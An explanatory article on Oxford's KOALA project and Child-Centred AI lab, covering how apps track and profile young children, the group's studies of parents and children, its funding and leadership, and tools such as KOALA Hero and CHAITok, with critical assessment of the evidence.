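# Jun Zhao's KOALA project and the Oxford Child-Centred AI lab

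## What are KOALA and the Oxford Child-Centred AI lab?

KOALA (Kids Online Anonymity and Lifelong Autonomy) is a University of Oxford research project on the personal data that mobile apps collect from young children. It began in December 2017 with ten months of funding. The computer scientist Jun Zhao and her colleagues have since pursued its questions in a larger group, the Oxford Child-Centred AI Design Lab (Oxford CCAI). The lab studies how apps, recommendation systems and generative AI affect children, and it designs and tests alternatives. It is part of the Human-Centred Computing group in Oxford's Department of Computer Science.

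Zhao came to research on children from computational biology, according to *Jun Zhao*, a University of Oxford profile in a series on women in AI. She came to computing late, among classmates who could already program, then spent her PhD and the first decade of her research career applying algorithms to the large amounts of data that genetic sequencing had begun to produce. In 2015 she became a parent. Around that time she and her colleagues were examining the data traffic of free mobile apps in general, and they found that even apps teaching toddlers the alphabet or counting sent large amounts of data to third parties without the users' knowledge or consent. Her own children's data was being sent too, and she recalls, "As a parent, I was outraged."

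KOALA's *Jun Presents at Oxford Computer Science Conference*, a note on a keynote Zhao gave in June 2022, dates the start of the group's work on children to the end of 2016. Zhao is now a senior researcher in the department and a fellow of Reuben College and the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university.

### How a free app makes money from a child's play

Developers of free games often earn money from advertising. They build in ready-made code from other companies to show adverts or to learn which parts of the game hold players' interest. This code is a tracker if it sends those companies information about what the user does. The lab says in *Oxford Child-Centred AI shares tips and tools*, a University of Oxford news item for parents, that companies then share the data across platforms until they have a detailed picture of the child, and that platforms use this picture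 to choose what the child sees.

In an invented example, seven-year-old Maya plays a free counting game on the family tablet. When she opens it, a tracker sends an advertising company the game's name, the time and a number that identifies the tablet. As she plays, the tracker may also send which levels she finishes, where she gives up and which adverts she taps. Nothing on the screen shows Maya or her parents that the tracker is sending this data.

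The same company's code is also in a drawing app and a video app on the tablet. Because all the apps use the same identifying number, the company can join their records. Somebody on this tablet opens alphabet and counting games, mostly between 4 and 6 pm on weekdays, and watches animal videos to the end. Software can infer that this is a young child who likes animals and is at home after school, even though nobody entered an age or an interest. The joined records and these guesses make up a profile. Zhao and Wang told the UK Parliament in June 2022, in *Written Evidence submitted by Oxford University Child-Centred AI initiative (OSB71)*, that companies regularly analyse children's data to predict their performance, preferences, interests, reliability, location and movements.

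Companies then make money from the profile. A firm that sells toy animals will pay more to advertise in the counting game on Maya's tablet than on a tablet it knows nothing about. The video app uses the same sort of record to choose a next video that kept similar children watching. Whatever she taps goes back into the profile, so each choice draws on more data than the last. The longer she stays, the more adverts the companies can sell. In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao argues that large platforms still make money from children's attention in this way despite new regulations and industry standards, and that they have made few if any fundamental changes to the underlying algorithms.

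Apps differ in how much they send, and a well-chosen animal video does Maya no obvious harm. In their evidence, Zhao and Wang were concerned with what the selecting system can do over time, and they asked legislators to treat this separately from harmful content. One of their examples was Instagram, which nudges users towards idealised images that can make young girls less satisfied with their bodies. Removing a single picture would not solve this, because the system would keep choosing others like it. Very young children may be least able to resist. Interviewed by Evans (2024) for *Child-centered AI researcher reveals critical need for a multisectoral approach*, Zhao described platforms that use rewards and other techniques from gaming to hold children's attention, and said that these reach children as young as three or four.

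Datafication is researchers' term for the recording, analysis and commercial use of what children do online, including inferences about them. Autonomy, the "A" in KOALA's name, is the ability to act in line with one's own beliefs, values and motivations. Agency is the ability to make meaningful choices and act on them, alone or with the help of others. If Maya wants to stop at teatime but keeps watching because the next video has already started, she has lost some autonomy. If she could turn off autoplay, or knew to ask her mother to do it, she would have some agency. The two ideas overlap, and Zhao treats them as closely related. A colleague once pointed out to her that agency is a Western idea, and she accepts that other cultures may not share it in the same form.

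### KOALA's aims and money

KOALA grew out of SOCIAM, an earlier Oxford project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. SOCIAM's researchers had found that apps tracked a large amount of personal information while young children used tablets. KOALA's founders explained in the University of Oxford's *Kids Online Anonymity & Lifelong Autonomy (KOALA)* why they wanted to follow this up. Tablets were becoming the main way for young children to go online, yet researchers understood the effects on teenagers and adults better, and few had studied how children under 11 perceive or cope with threats to their privacy.

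The project therefore focused first on children aged 6 to 10. Its stated goal was to find out how data collection by mobile apps affects their general wellbeing. It partnered with the Anna Freud National Centre for Children and Families, a mental health charity, and planned to work with the charity's researchers as well as parents, teachers and children.

That was a lot to attempt in ten months, and the first publications addressed narrower questions. A 2018 report by Zhao, Ulrik Lyngs and Nigel Shadbolt covered parents' privacy concerns about children's apps. The first study with children examined how 6- to 10-year-olds understand privacy risks. Both examined what people know and worry about. To show that tracking changes a child's wellbeing, researchers would need a different kind of study, such as one comparing children whose apps track them heavily with similar children whose apps do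 not, over time.

KOALA's first grant came from Oxford's EPSRC Impact Acceleration Account, which makes small awards to help put research to practical use. The grant covered ten months from 1 December 2017. The university's *EPSRC Impact Acceleration Account Projects 2017-2022* lists KOALA among the partnership grants of August 2017, with Shadbolt, a professor of computer science and Zhao's senior colleague, as principal investigator. He was formally responsible for the grant, although people now associate KOALA with Zhao.

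A second grant, from the university's COVID Rebuilding Momentum Fund, ran from February 2021 to December 2022. KOALA's website names only these two funding sources, so the project seems to have had no grant of its own between autumn 2018 and early 2021. The group still published during that gap. Zhao's personal website, *Research Age-Appropriate AI for Children at Oxford University*, lists the study with children as a 2019 paper at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, and a study of children's app developers as a 2020 paper there. During the second grant, the group presented KOALA Hero, an app that informs families about the data risks of the apps on their devices.

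### From one project to a lab

In 2018, before the second grant, the group widened its focus from data privacy to include what it called algorithmic risks, according to the KOALA note on Zhao's keynote. These are the effects of systems that use the data to select content for children or make decisions about them. The change follows from how tracking works, because data collection is only the first stage and children encounter the later ones. Zhao told Evans that the group had come to think much of the public argument about screen time and unsuitable content might be about the manipulation of behaviour.

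The group pursued this wider subject under the name Oxford CCAI. Its exact starting date is uncertain, but it existed by 8 June 2022, the date of the evidence that Zhao and Wang submitted to Parliament on behalf of "Oxford University's Child-Centred AI initiative". They also gave a web address for the initiative. The name was not fixed at first. The University of Oxford's news item for parents still described the initiative as new and Zhao as its co-founder. That item promotes a set of "data cards" that Zhao's website dates to December 2023. Zhao's more recent article on autonomy and agency describes her as the founder of a "Design Lab". KOALA continued, and its website describes it as a sub-theme of Oxford CCAI.

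A second successor, Ethical Web and Data Architectures (EWADA), is more technical. This Oxford Martin School programme, newly funded in June 2022, develops ways for people to control their personal data. One of its aims is to process data locally, so that a useful service need not depend on a company's central store. Supporting children and families is one important use of this work among several. In Maya's case, KOALA would help her parents see what data the counting game sends out, while EWADA's researchers would try to build a system in which the game did not need to send it.

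CHAILD (Children's Agency in the Age of AI: Leveraging Interdisciplinarity) is the project furthest from the original subject of apps and trackers. According to the University of Oxford's *CHAILD*, it runs from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2027 and aims for a basic understanding of children's agency in the age of AI. It starts from the complaint that adults mostly respond to online risk with restriction, which gives children little practice in making their own choices. The department concedes that children under five may find it difficult to make meaningful decisions.

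UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national body that brings together the public research councils, funds CHAILD through a pilot scheme for research that crosses the councils' usual boundaries. The scheme's first round, in which CHAILD won its funding, was worth £32.4 million in total, according to the University of Oxford's *New research advancing children's digital autonomy receives UKRI funding*. Computer scientists work on the project with philosophers from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and learning scientists from University College London. By July 2025 the team included Isobel Voysey, who had designed robots for children; the philosopher Leslye Dias Duran; and Vidminas Vizgirda, whom the two universities appointed jointly. Oxford CCAI's *The Year of 2025* (2026) reports that in its first year the team reviewed the literature on designing for agency and launched a study of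 generative AI with children and young people.

The Ethical Design programme, which also dates from 2025, is aimed at people who make products. Oxford CCAI's *OxfordCCAI receives two new grants!* (2025) describes its funding. One grant, from the university's impact fund, supports work with companies and policy bodies on building ethical design into new products. The other, from the government agency Innovate UK, pays for online training modules and a web-based prototype. FamStudio is the outside partner, and Reuben College supports the programme through its Generation AI initiative. In 2025 the team ran a workshop for 20 industry designers and tried out a curriculum on designing for children's agency, which it planned to release for free in 2026.

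### Who leads what

Zhao leads Oxford CCAI. She is also the principal investigator of Ethical Design's university grant, according to the University of Oxford's award list, *EPSRC Impact Acceleration Account Projects 2022-27* (2025). KOALA started with the same kind of award, but that one was not in her name.

Sources differ more on who leads CHAILD. The University of Oxford's grant announcement named Shadbolt as leader and Zhao as co-investigator. Oxford CCAI's *CHAILD* lists Shadbolt as principal investigator and Zhao as "project co-lead", and Zhao's departmental page includes CHAILD among the projects she is leading. Much of the difference is in terminology, because UKRI now uses "project lead" for a principal investigator and "project co-lead" for a co-investigator. *How can AI support children's agency?*, a set of slides by Dias Duran (2026), lists all the lab's other co-leads as co-investigators,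 including Manolis Mavrikis of University College London and Beeban Kidron of the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity. It also lists Shadbolt as a co-investigator, but formally he is the principal investigator and Zhao is one of several co-investigators. Sources also differ on EWADA, which Zhao counts among the projects she leads, while Jesus College, Oxford gives Shadbolt's title as director of the programme.

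Grant titles are also a poor guide to who did the research. Ge (Tiffany) Wang, Zhao's co-author on the evidence to Parliament, is first author on many of the group's main papers, including a 2021 study of parental control apps and a 2022 review of AI systems for children. Shadbolt and Zhao supervised her Oxford doctorate from 2019 to 2024, and her thesis was on tools that give children and families more control over their data. After a year at Stanford, she became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2025. She still publishes with Zhao.

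The younger CHAILD researchers have begun to take on a similar role. Oxford CCAI's *OxfordCCAI/CHAILD at CHI2026* (2026) reports that Vizgirda and Voysey led a workshop at CHI in Barcelona in April 2026 on how children make decisions with friends, parents and teachers. Voysey is also the first author of a 2026 review of research on agency in children's interactions with AI.

In November 2026, Zhao's departmental page, *Jun Zhao*, still listed CHAILD, Ethical Design and EWADA as her current projects. CHAILD's grant runs out at the end of January 2027, and she names no project to follow it.

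## What did KOALA find that children and parents know about data collection?

Zhao and her colleagues first studied parents, who decide which apps most young children get. They did the fieldwork in the summer of 2017, a few months before KOALA's grant began, and published the results in the project's first two reports. Studies with children followed in 2018 and 2021.

### Parents look at the content first

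*What privacy concerns do parents have about children's mobile apps* (Zhao, Lyngs and Shadbolt, 2018) reports a survey of parents whose child, aged 6 to 10, regularly used a tablet or smartphone. The researchers recruited the parents through Prolific, a website that finds people for online surveys. They received 250 responses and excluded 29 because the child was too young or too old, leaving 221. Of the parents, 78% lived in the UK and 15% in the United States.

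More than four in five parents said they considered an app's content before installing it, 70% considered its price, and 65% considered whether it collected sensitive information. Unsuitable content was also the most common reason for refusing or removing an app, given by 57% of parents, while 26% had done so because the app was taking too much information about their child.

Ticking "collects sensitive information" on a list takes a parent little effort, so the 65% figure may be too high. Each parent also named two of the child's favourite apps, which allowed one check on behaviour. Ten of the 14 most popular apps had access to sensitive data, such as contacts, location or a number that identifies the device. Parents who were very concerned about privacy were just as likely as the rest to name such apps. Zhao and colleagues concluded that concern does not lead to consistent choices. That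 may be right, but YouTube alone had 110 mentions, and if half the families name the same app, the answers vary too little to show much effect of concern. A worried parent might also let the child keep a favourite app but change its settings.

In the survey, 61% of parents had never heard of the sections for children and families in Apple's and Google's app stores. Knowing about these sections might not have protected anyone from tracking, because the Oxford group and others had found about as many trackers in Google's family apps as in games and news apps for a general audience.

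*Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks* (Zhao, 2018) adds interviews with 12 families in Oxfordshire to results from the same survey as the first report. The two reports' survey figures do not always match. The share of parents who said that the child might have installed a favourite app alone is 19% in the first report and 13% in the second.

Ten of the 12 parents Zhao interviewed did not know what data the apps collected about their family, or who received it. Two families had taken the SIM cards out of their children's phones to keep the children off the internet, and realised only later that the phones could still connect through wifi. At the end of each interview, the researchers showed the family a prototype that charted where the child's favourite apps might send data. Nine parents said they were now more worried.

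In the survey, 83% of parents were happy with their child's awareness of privacy risks. But most of the 14 children interviewed had no clear answer when asked about a favourite app requesting access to the camera, location or photos. A six-year-old boy said, "I don't know what would happen. I will press yes." Only four, all among the older children, could reason about such requests. One eight-year-old would share his location with a map app but not a weather app, because someone might use that information to break into his home. His mother had talked to him about this. Parents stayed in the room throughout, which Zhao accepts may have affected what the children said.

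### Three stories about a koala

For the next study, *I make up a silly name* (2019), Zhao, Wang and colleagues held 12 focus groups between June and August 2018 with 29 children aged 6 to 10, without their parents in the room. Half of the groups met at the university and half in schools, where a teacher or teaching assistant was usually present. KOALA's third report, *Are Children Fully Aware of Online Privacy Risks* (Wang, Zhao and Shadbolt, 2019), covers the same groups.

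Each child picked a soft toy and played a character. The group then read story cards about Bertie, an eight-year-old koala who likes tablets but does not always know what to do when something odd happens. The researchers avoided words like "dangerous". They asked the children what Bertie should do, what they would do themselves, and why.

| What happens to Bertie | How the children explained it | What they would do |
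|---|---|---|
| A new video appears after the one he was watching | Mostly "autoplay"; three groups said that YouTubers want to make money | Play it and see (all but one group) |
| A pop-up in a game asks him for personal information | "Hacking", or a trick to make him buy things | Stop, delete the app or tell someone |
| A free app sends his data to other companies | "Hacking" or "tracking", with little idea of who receives the data | Stop using the app; ten groups would also involve parents |

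Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the situation, and a fact need not be secret to be private. Suppose Maya, the girl with the counting game, has a nut allergy. Her mother tells the school nurse and expects the nurse to tell the cook, but she would object if the nurse told an advertiser the same fact.

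The researchers broke each flow into four parts:

- **Attributes:** the kind of information that moves.
- **Actors:** the person it is about, the sender and the recipient.
- **Context:** the situation, with its usual expectations.
- **Transmission principle:** the way the information passes from sender to recipient.

They then judged how much of the flow the children had understood. A child could recognise a risk accurately, understand it vaguely or miss it.

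In a full explanation of the first story, Bertie is watching videos for fun (the context). YouTube (an actor) records what he watches (the attribute) automatically, without asking him each time (the transmission principle). It then uses the record to choose a video he is likely to watch. Every answer that Zhao and colleagues report left out part of this.

Children in seven groups said autoplay had brought up the new video and did not ask how it was chosen, which the researchers counted as a missed risk. A group of eight-year-olds knew more, explaining that people who make videos want subscribers because subscribers bring money. But they did not mention information about Bertie going to anyone, and they saw nothing to object to. A pair of ten-year-olds came closest to explaining the choice. One used the word "recommended" and the other suggested, "maybe he watched other videos like that".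 They had identified Bertie's viewing history as the information used, but could not say who was doing the recommending. The researchers classed both answers as vague.

The scoring is a little harsh on the first group. Autoplay is the correct name for the feature that starts the next video, and a child can use the word without thinking the choice is random. If the researchers had asked "why this video and not another?", some of these groups might have moved up to "vague". But the word did affect children's behaviour. Those who thought of autoplay let the video run, and a ten-year-old girl said autoplay sometimes brought up pictures of dead people.

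The word "hacking" had the opposite effect and made children cautious. They used it for many things, including stealing data, taking over an account and burgling a house. One ten-year-old used it for Snapchat's location tracking, which she had blocked with the app's "ghost mode". Hardly any of the children could define hacking, but they all knew it was bad, so they stopped what they were doing or fetched a parent. Children whose understanding was equally vague were cautious or relaxed depending on which word came to mind.

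The paper reports that the children who mentioned hacking without explaining it were mainly "under 8", and it counts 11 children in that age group. Its table of ages lists only five children under eight, and 11 is the number aged eight or younger. The team did not set out to compare ages, and the numbers were too small to show at what age understanding improves.

Children were much better at protecting their information when a request was direct and came from a person. One ten-year-old girl used a made-up name so that people online would not learn her real one. A nine-year-old accepted friend requests only from people she knew who had asked her in person. Children rarely thought about companies. Two ten-year-olds trusted Talking Tom, a game in which they spoke to a cartoon cat, because they had played it for a long time and nothing had happened. But tracking leaves no sign that a child could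 notice, so their experience could not show whether the app was tracking them.

The stories about Bertie the koala may be better at drawing out the advice children have heard than at predicting what they would do. In the first story, half the groups said that Bertie should tell his parents about the new video, but nearly all the children would have played it without telling their own. In the third, every child promised to give up a favourite app if it sent data away, which is hard to believe given their answers to the first. The families had volunteered and mostly lived in an affluent area near a university, so other British children may well know less.

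### Parents in Shanghai

KOALA repeated the parent survey in China. Wang, Zhao and Shadbolt (2019), in *What concerns do Chinese parents have about their children's digital adoption* (report 3.5), surveyed 593 parents of 6- to 10-year-olds through primary schools in the Shanghai area. These parents also worried more about content than data, and even more about screen time. Only 10% thought their child faced privacy risks worth noticing, while 41% saw few or no risks or had never considered the matter. About 62% had never or very rarely discussed privacy with their child.

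The Shanghai parents also seemed less worried than the mostly British parents surveyed in 2017. When told what strangers or companies could do with a child's location, 49% were very concerned, compared with 69% in the earlier survey. Wang and colleagues suggest that an authoritarian style of parenting explains some of the differences, such as the Shanghai parents' greater readiness to delete apps, but they did not measure parenting style. The samples were also recruited differently, one from schools in a single city and the other from an online panel. On one question, the Shanghai parents look more alert to data collection, as 35% gave the amount of information an app collected about their child as a reason to remove it, compared with 26% in 2017. Within Shanghai, parents who spent more time online or knew more about computing were more concerned about privacy, so familiarity with technology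 may matter more than nationality.

### What children say about profiling

By 2021 the group was asking about datafication as a whole, including what platforms infer from children's data. For *Don't make assumptions about me!* (2022), Wang, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 48 children aged 7 to 13 individually, nearly all online. Parents set up the device and left. Each child first used YouTube as usual, looking for a favourite video, searching for a topic and waiting to see what came next. Then the interviewer played two short films about Lola, a ten-year-old who likes YouTube. The films showed YouTube as a magic pot that takes in data and works out things about her.

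All 48 children said they knew that YouTube recorded what they watched and searched for, but the first film had just told them so, and some probably hadn't known it before. Their explanations are better evidence of what they understood. Many said that YouTube guesses things such as a child's age or school, and some added that it sorts people into groups. One described a profile as "what type of person they think you are", and said that this was different from a list of interests. Few of the children in 2018 connected a new video with what Bertie had watched before, and none of their reported answers included the idea that a company forms a picture of the viewer.

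Age does not seem to explain the improvement, since half of the 2021 children were between 7 and 10 and Wang and colleagues found no strong differences by age. They noticed, but did not measure, that children who had talked about data at home or at school explained it best. The films and three more years of YouTube may each account for part of the improvement.

The children were much less sure where data goes and who profits from it. Only five could explain how it might pass from one platform to another, though 22 thought Google was involved. Nineteen believed they could take their data back by deleting the app. Two-thirds thought the record of what they had watched belonged to YouTube, and only seven mentioned that platforms might make money from data.

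The interviewers then described YouTube showing dolls and make-up to girls and robots to boys, or advertising more expensive things to some children than to others. The children were indignant, and the paper's title comes from one of them. But as with Bertie, many of the same children judged their own case less strictly than an invented one, doubting that this happened on their own YouTube or saying that it would make no difference. Almost all (46) wanted to be able to stop platforms from using their data in ways they did not know about, but only 11 knew how to turn off autoplay.

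Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *It's Like How Mom Cooks for You*, repeated these interviews in Hangzhou, China, in late 2022 with 36 children aged 11 to 14. Although this group was older, it had no fewer of these gaps. Twenty-nine thought a platform kept their data to itself, and 23 thought the record of their viewing belonged to the platform or to whoever had uploaded the videos. Nearly all thought inference meant choosing videos they would like. Most considered it fair if the guess was accurate, so they thought advertising dolls to girls was fine because girls like dolls. Only two thought inference could be unfair.

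Zhu and colleagues relate this to pragmatism and collectivism in Chinese culture, although they say they did not intend to compare countries. The interview may also have contributed. The Chinese films replaced the magic pot with a cook who learns what each diner likes, which is a friendly picture of data collection. The child quoted in the title was borrowing the researchers' image when saying that a mother who is told nothing will only make chicken soup.

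Research from outside Oxford supports the main finding. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Mariya Stoilova and colleagues held focus groups with 169 British children aged 11 to 16. The children thought of data mainly as something that passes between people, and misunderstood how companies and public institutions such as schools use it. The research company Revealing Reality is following children over several years for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In *Children’s data lives, in their own words*, the company says it too suspects that children rarely think about data sharing while online. But it warns against taking children's answers about data at face value. That warning also applies to KOALA's studies, which depend heavily on what people say.

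*Calculating Connection vs. Risk* (Akter, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by analysing 1,318 excerpts from the private Instagram conversations of Americans aged 13 to 21. These young people discussed scams and hacked accounts knowledgeably, but many still gave friends their passwords as a sign of trust. The researchers searched for words such as "hacked" and "password", so the study cannot show what the same people thought about tracking by companies. It is evidence against the idea that children who understand a risk will avoid it, because these young people often understood the risk but cared more about the friendship. In the 2018 focus groups, a ten-year-old similarly said that she would not bother to check a game her friends were playing.

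## How does the group work with families and schools, and do its tools help?

Many parents try to protect their children online with parental control apps, which limit or record what a child does on a device. *Exploring the KOALA Hero Toolkit* (Zhao and Wang, 2024) cites a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which 70% of parents of 3- to 17-year-olds had used technology to control their child's access to online content. The Oxford group objects that parental control apps do nothing about data collection. It has built alternatives for families and children, and run clubs and sessions for young people and teachers.

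### The case against monitoring

Zhao made her argument in a talk at the AI@Oxford event in September 2019. The script, KOALA's *Parents, Please Stop Monitoring Your Children*, is less critical of parents than its title suggests. She began by saying that she was not giving parenting advice, and she mostly blamed companies that build products on children's data and leave parents to cope.

The group surveyed the top 200 parental apps in Google's store and found that most either locked the device or tracked the child. Zhao compared the tracking apps to those people install to track a partner. Parents of older children told the researchers that children would get around the controls, and that controls did not teach them to cope by themselves. Controls also don't stop a child's apps from sending out data. If Maya's parents limit her counting game to half an hour a day, it still sends out whatever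 it collects in that time.

The point about data is hard to dispute. Whether monitoring harms a child's judgement is less clear, because the talk relies on parents' worries, and parents of younger children believed that shielding them was their responsibility. *Protection or Punishment?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers in which more parental control was associated with more online risks. But parents may tighten control because something has already gone wrong. The paper also cites research suggesting that family conflict depends less on whether parents restrict or monitor than on how they do it, for instance whether they explain the rules and take the child's feelings seriously.

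Their own study reviewed 58 popular Android parental control apps in the summer of 2020. Two researchers worked through each app screen by screen, first as the parent and then as the child. They compared the features with those in a 2017 review of 75 apps by Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues.

| Feature | Apps in 2017 | Apps in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent sees time spent on the device | 8% | 94% |
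| Parent sees websites visited | 37% | 83% |
| Parent sees the child's location | 29% | 53% |
| Parent can block apps | 52% | 91% |
| Child receives reports on their own use | 5% | 8% |

Only 27 of the 58 apps had been in the earlier review, and the Oxford researchers kept only apps with at least 10,000 downloads, so differences in selection may explain part of the growth. Just 12% of the 2020 apps let the child see the rules, 6% explained the reasons for them, and 4% encouraged parents and children to set them together.

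The researchers also analysed 3,264 user reviews, 746 of them by children, whom they identified from phrases such as "my mom" and "I'm a kid". A poster on the study, *Protection or Punishment?* (2022), includes complaints about too much information ("We don't want to know everything") and too many settings ("Lost in choices"). KOALA's *Parental Control Apps for Children* recommends making controls more transparent, and controlling or monitoring by category of app or activity instead of using detailed surveillance. Wang and colleagues would also let parents start with strict rules and relax them as the child learns to handle risks. This is a form of scaffolding, which is support that lets a child do what they cannot yet do alone.

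The group does not want parents to give up all controls. Its evidence on which controls work is limited, because a child's angry review shows that the child resents an app but is weak evidence of whether the app prevented harm. In *Data-Driven Parenting*, Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao (2024) point out that parents often monitor children without the children's knowledge, and call for research and policy to make sure that monitoring does good.

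### How five families changed KOALA Hero

KOALA Hero is the group's Android app for showing families the trackers on a child's device. The group developed it partly through co-design, in which future users help design the product. In *KOALA Hero*, Zhao, Duron and Wang (2022) describe three workshops with five families, whose children were aged 6 to 10. Each family looked up five of the child's apps in a prototype and decided whether they were good for the child. The prototype showed the companies and places that might receive the child's data, along with expert reviews from Common Sense Media, which rates apps for families.

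The families did not always trust the reviews. One mother could not see why Pokémon Go was rated 13 and over, and her child agreed. Two families found the tracking information very useful, and three thought it merely good to know. One parent said that regulating tracking was a job for institutions, and another cared more about an app's educational value than about the data it took. Families said the information might be truly useful only if they could act on it, such as by stopping a particular company. Parents also struggled to explain what they saw and to keep their children interested.

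The researchers responded by adding short videos and buttons for blocking trackers. The videos explained tracking through stories in which trackers were "cookie monsters" that passed messages about the child to one another.

The parents and the researchers differed on whether children should manage risks themselves. Four of the five parents did not prefer this approach, and only one wanted alerts to go straight to the child. The majority's view is reasonable for children so young, since few children of that age could reason about an app's requests in the group's earlier interviews. The researchers nevertheless meant the new version for children aged seven and over to use on their own devices, with or without their parents.

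### How the app finds and blocks trackers

KOALA Hero uses TrackerControl, an existing tool by Konrad Kollnig and Shadbolt, to do the technical work. In the version that Wang, Zhao and colleagues presented in *KOALA Hero Toolkit* (2024), it would deal with Maya's counting game as follows:

1. It searches the game's code for known tracking software, using a public database. This works even if nobody has opened the game.
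2. While Maya plays, it watches the game's internet traffic from inside the tablet. To do this it uses Android's VPN function, which lets one app handle the connections of the others. It compares the addresses that the game contacts with lists of addresses belonging to trackers.
3. It shows how many trackers the game has, sorts them into essential, advertising, social and other, and marks on a map where the data goes.
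4. If the family presses "block" beside a company's name, it stops the game from connecting to that company's tracker.

The app can miss a tracker that is not yet on any list, and the tracking code it finds in a game may not have sent any data, so the number on the screen is only a rough guide to the risk. Blocking a tracker does not bring back data that has already left the tablet, and a company can still record what Maya does inside its own app.

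The map can show that data went to an advertising company, but not what the company concluded about Maya. The group added 18 printed data cards to help families think about this. Each card describes a type of data, such as location or search history, with an example like "You are friends with Sarah and Tom on Snapchat". Parents and children can combine cards and guess what a company might work out from them. Worksheets then take them through three of the child's favourite apps, one each for social media, gaming and education. For each app they look at the trackers, discuss the cards, decide what to block and write down their thoughts.

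### The trial with 17 families

Wang and colleagues tried the toolkit in May and June 2023 with 17 parents and their 23 children, aged 10 to 14. Each family came to the researchers' lab for about an hour and a half. Parents and children filled in separate surveys and watched a one-minute video, in which colourful elves had replaced the cookie monsters. They then used the toolkit for 40 minutes and discussed what they had found.

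At the start, 14 of the 17 parents were concerned about data collection. Fifteen wanted to discuss it with their children, but only three felt confident doing so. Eleven of the 23 children thought their data stayed inside the app. Most parents and children said they did not know how companies could use data to infer personal things about them.

The number of trackers surprised almost everyone. A 13-year-old who had expected perhaps two a day saw about 20 in a single game. Families then began to think about what the data might reveal. An 11-year-old suggested that a company could work out someone's ethnicity by combining a friend list, language and browsing history. One parent asked why an educational app had an "essential" tracker from Amazon and compared it to a school handing out shopping brochures at the gate.

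Families made different decisions. Some allowed only essential trackers, some made an exception for an educational app they valued, and a few blocked the largest companies wherever the app would still work. Two siblings disagreed about a piano game the younger one loved, and the older one proposed blocking only its social trackers so they could keep playing. In another family, a mother saw no reason to block trackers that "just send you stuff you like", and her 13-year-old argued with her. Wang and colleagues report that discussions became more balanced over the session, partly because the children knew more about their favourite apps than their parents did.

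These signs are encouraging, and the variety of decisions suggests that families were not just blocking everything out of alarm. But the trial had no comparison group and only one session per family, so it cannot show whether the toolkit worked better than an ordinary conversation about data, or whether anyone was still blocking trackers a month later. Families could keep the app and take the cards home, and the researchers hoped to follow up with diary studies. They say they do not present the toolkit as an educational tool, because that claim would require formal assessment. They also avoided treating the survey answers as measurements.

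The participants were also unusual in that 12 of the 17 parents had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 10 of the 23 children went to private schools. The children were older than those in the workshops, so the trial did not test whether a seven-year-old could use the blocking buttons sensibly, which the 2022 parents had doubted.

Zhao and Wang take the results to support involving families instead of controlling and monitoring children. The trial did not compare these approaches, and 11 of the 17 parents already used parental controls. Such families might use KOALA Hero in addition to their existing controls.

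The app does not seem to have reached the public. It was not in any public app store when the 2024 paper appeared, and Zhao and Wang wanted to run a longer study with more families before releasing it. Oxford CCAI's website lists news and publications into 2026, but no such study or release. The University of Oxford says the data cards and worksheets are available to parents on the same website. Families can use these to hold the discussion at home, but without the app that detects and blocks the trackers.

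### Giving children control of their data

The group has also asked children what help they would like. For *Treat me as your friend, not a number in your database* (2023), Wang, Zhao and colleagues held ten co-design sessions with 53 British children aged 7 to 14. They concluded that no single design would suit all children, and that children wanted more humane services that supported their autonomy. Co-design can show what children ask for, but researchers still have to build it and find out whether it helps.

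CHAITok tries to do this for social media. *CHAITok* (Zhao and Wang, 2024) describes it as an Android app that looks like TikTok but lets children control which of their data it uses to recommend videos. The data stays in a personal data store that belongs to the child. If Maya were older and used CHAITok, she might let it learn from the animal videos she watched but not from the rest of her viewing.

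The researchers tried the CHAITok prototype with 109 children aged 10 to 13 in 27 group sessions at their schools. Almost all the children felt they had no autonomy over their data on existing platforms. About a third found it hard to stop using these platforms, and some reported trouble sleeping after using their phones before bed. After about an hour with the prototype, most felt safer, more empowered and more respected.

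Zhao and Wang contrast this with the common belief that children cannot make autonomous decisions, but the result does not disprove that belief. A child can enjoy having controls without using them well, and may stop using them once they are no longer new. A stronger test would check whether the children's choices matched what they said they wanted, and whether they kept making such choices over weeks of normal use. In May 2024 the researchers were still exploring how to release CHAITok for everyday use.

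Two later projects extend the work to smart homes and social media. Oxford CCAI lists FamiData Hub, published in 2025, as a "speculative design exploration" of data collection in smart homes. In speculative design, researchers use an imagined product to draw out people's hopes and worries before anyone builds it. The Data Mirror is meant to help adolescents see and change how social media platforms profile them. Its paper was still under review at the start of 2026.

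### Clubs and classrooms

The group's work with schools began with research, including the 2018 focus groups and a visit to primary school pupils in China in the summer of 2019, and later included teaching. KOALA's *Leys-Oxford App Club* describes a six-week course for young people at the Leys Community Development Initiative, a youth organisation in Oxford. They learned how a team develops an app and designed one to replace the paper sign-in system for events at their centre. The club finished in May 2022, and the organisers planned to test the app with visitors that summer. KOALA's *Oxford CCAI Present at Oxford MPLS Science Together* reports that the team also ran a taster session for 27 students from the Oxford Academy. These sessions were about making apps and had little direct connection to tracking.

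An after-school club in spring 2023 was much closer to the group's research. Oxford CCAI's *Report for the Outreach of OXCCAI* covers four weekly sessions of about 90 minutes with six children aged 9 to 11 at Whitchurch Primary School in Oxfordshire. The children worked with FamilyFun, a fictional AI app that recommends weekend outings.

In the first week, the children sorted cards into data they would share with the app, would not share, or were unsure about. In the second, each group played a family deciding what to share, then played the app and guessed what the other group's family would enjoy. They found that more data allowed better guesses, and that people disagreed about what was worth sharing. The last two weeks covered five problems, including gender bias, advertising and the filter bubble, in which an app keeps recommending more of the same. For the filter bubble, the children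 invented a "cool-down" setting that made the app wait before offering something similar. They also noticed that designers could lead people into agreeing to terms that mainly helped the company.

The children took an assessment before and after the club, but the report gives no scores and relies on what they said, drew and designed. When they designed their own AI platforms, both groups produced recommendation systems much like FamilyFun. Oxford CCAI suggests that they did not know enough about other kinds of AI, so it is unclear whether they could apply the same ideas to systems such as chatbots, although they had heard of ChatGPT before the club began.

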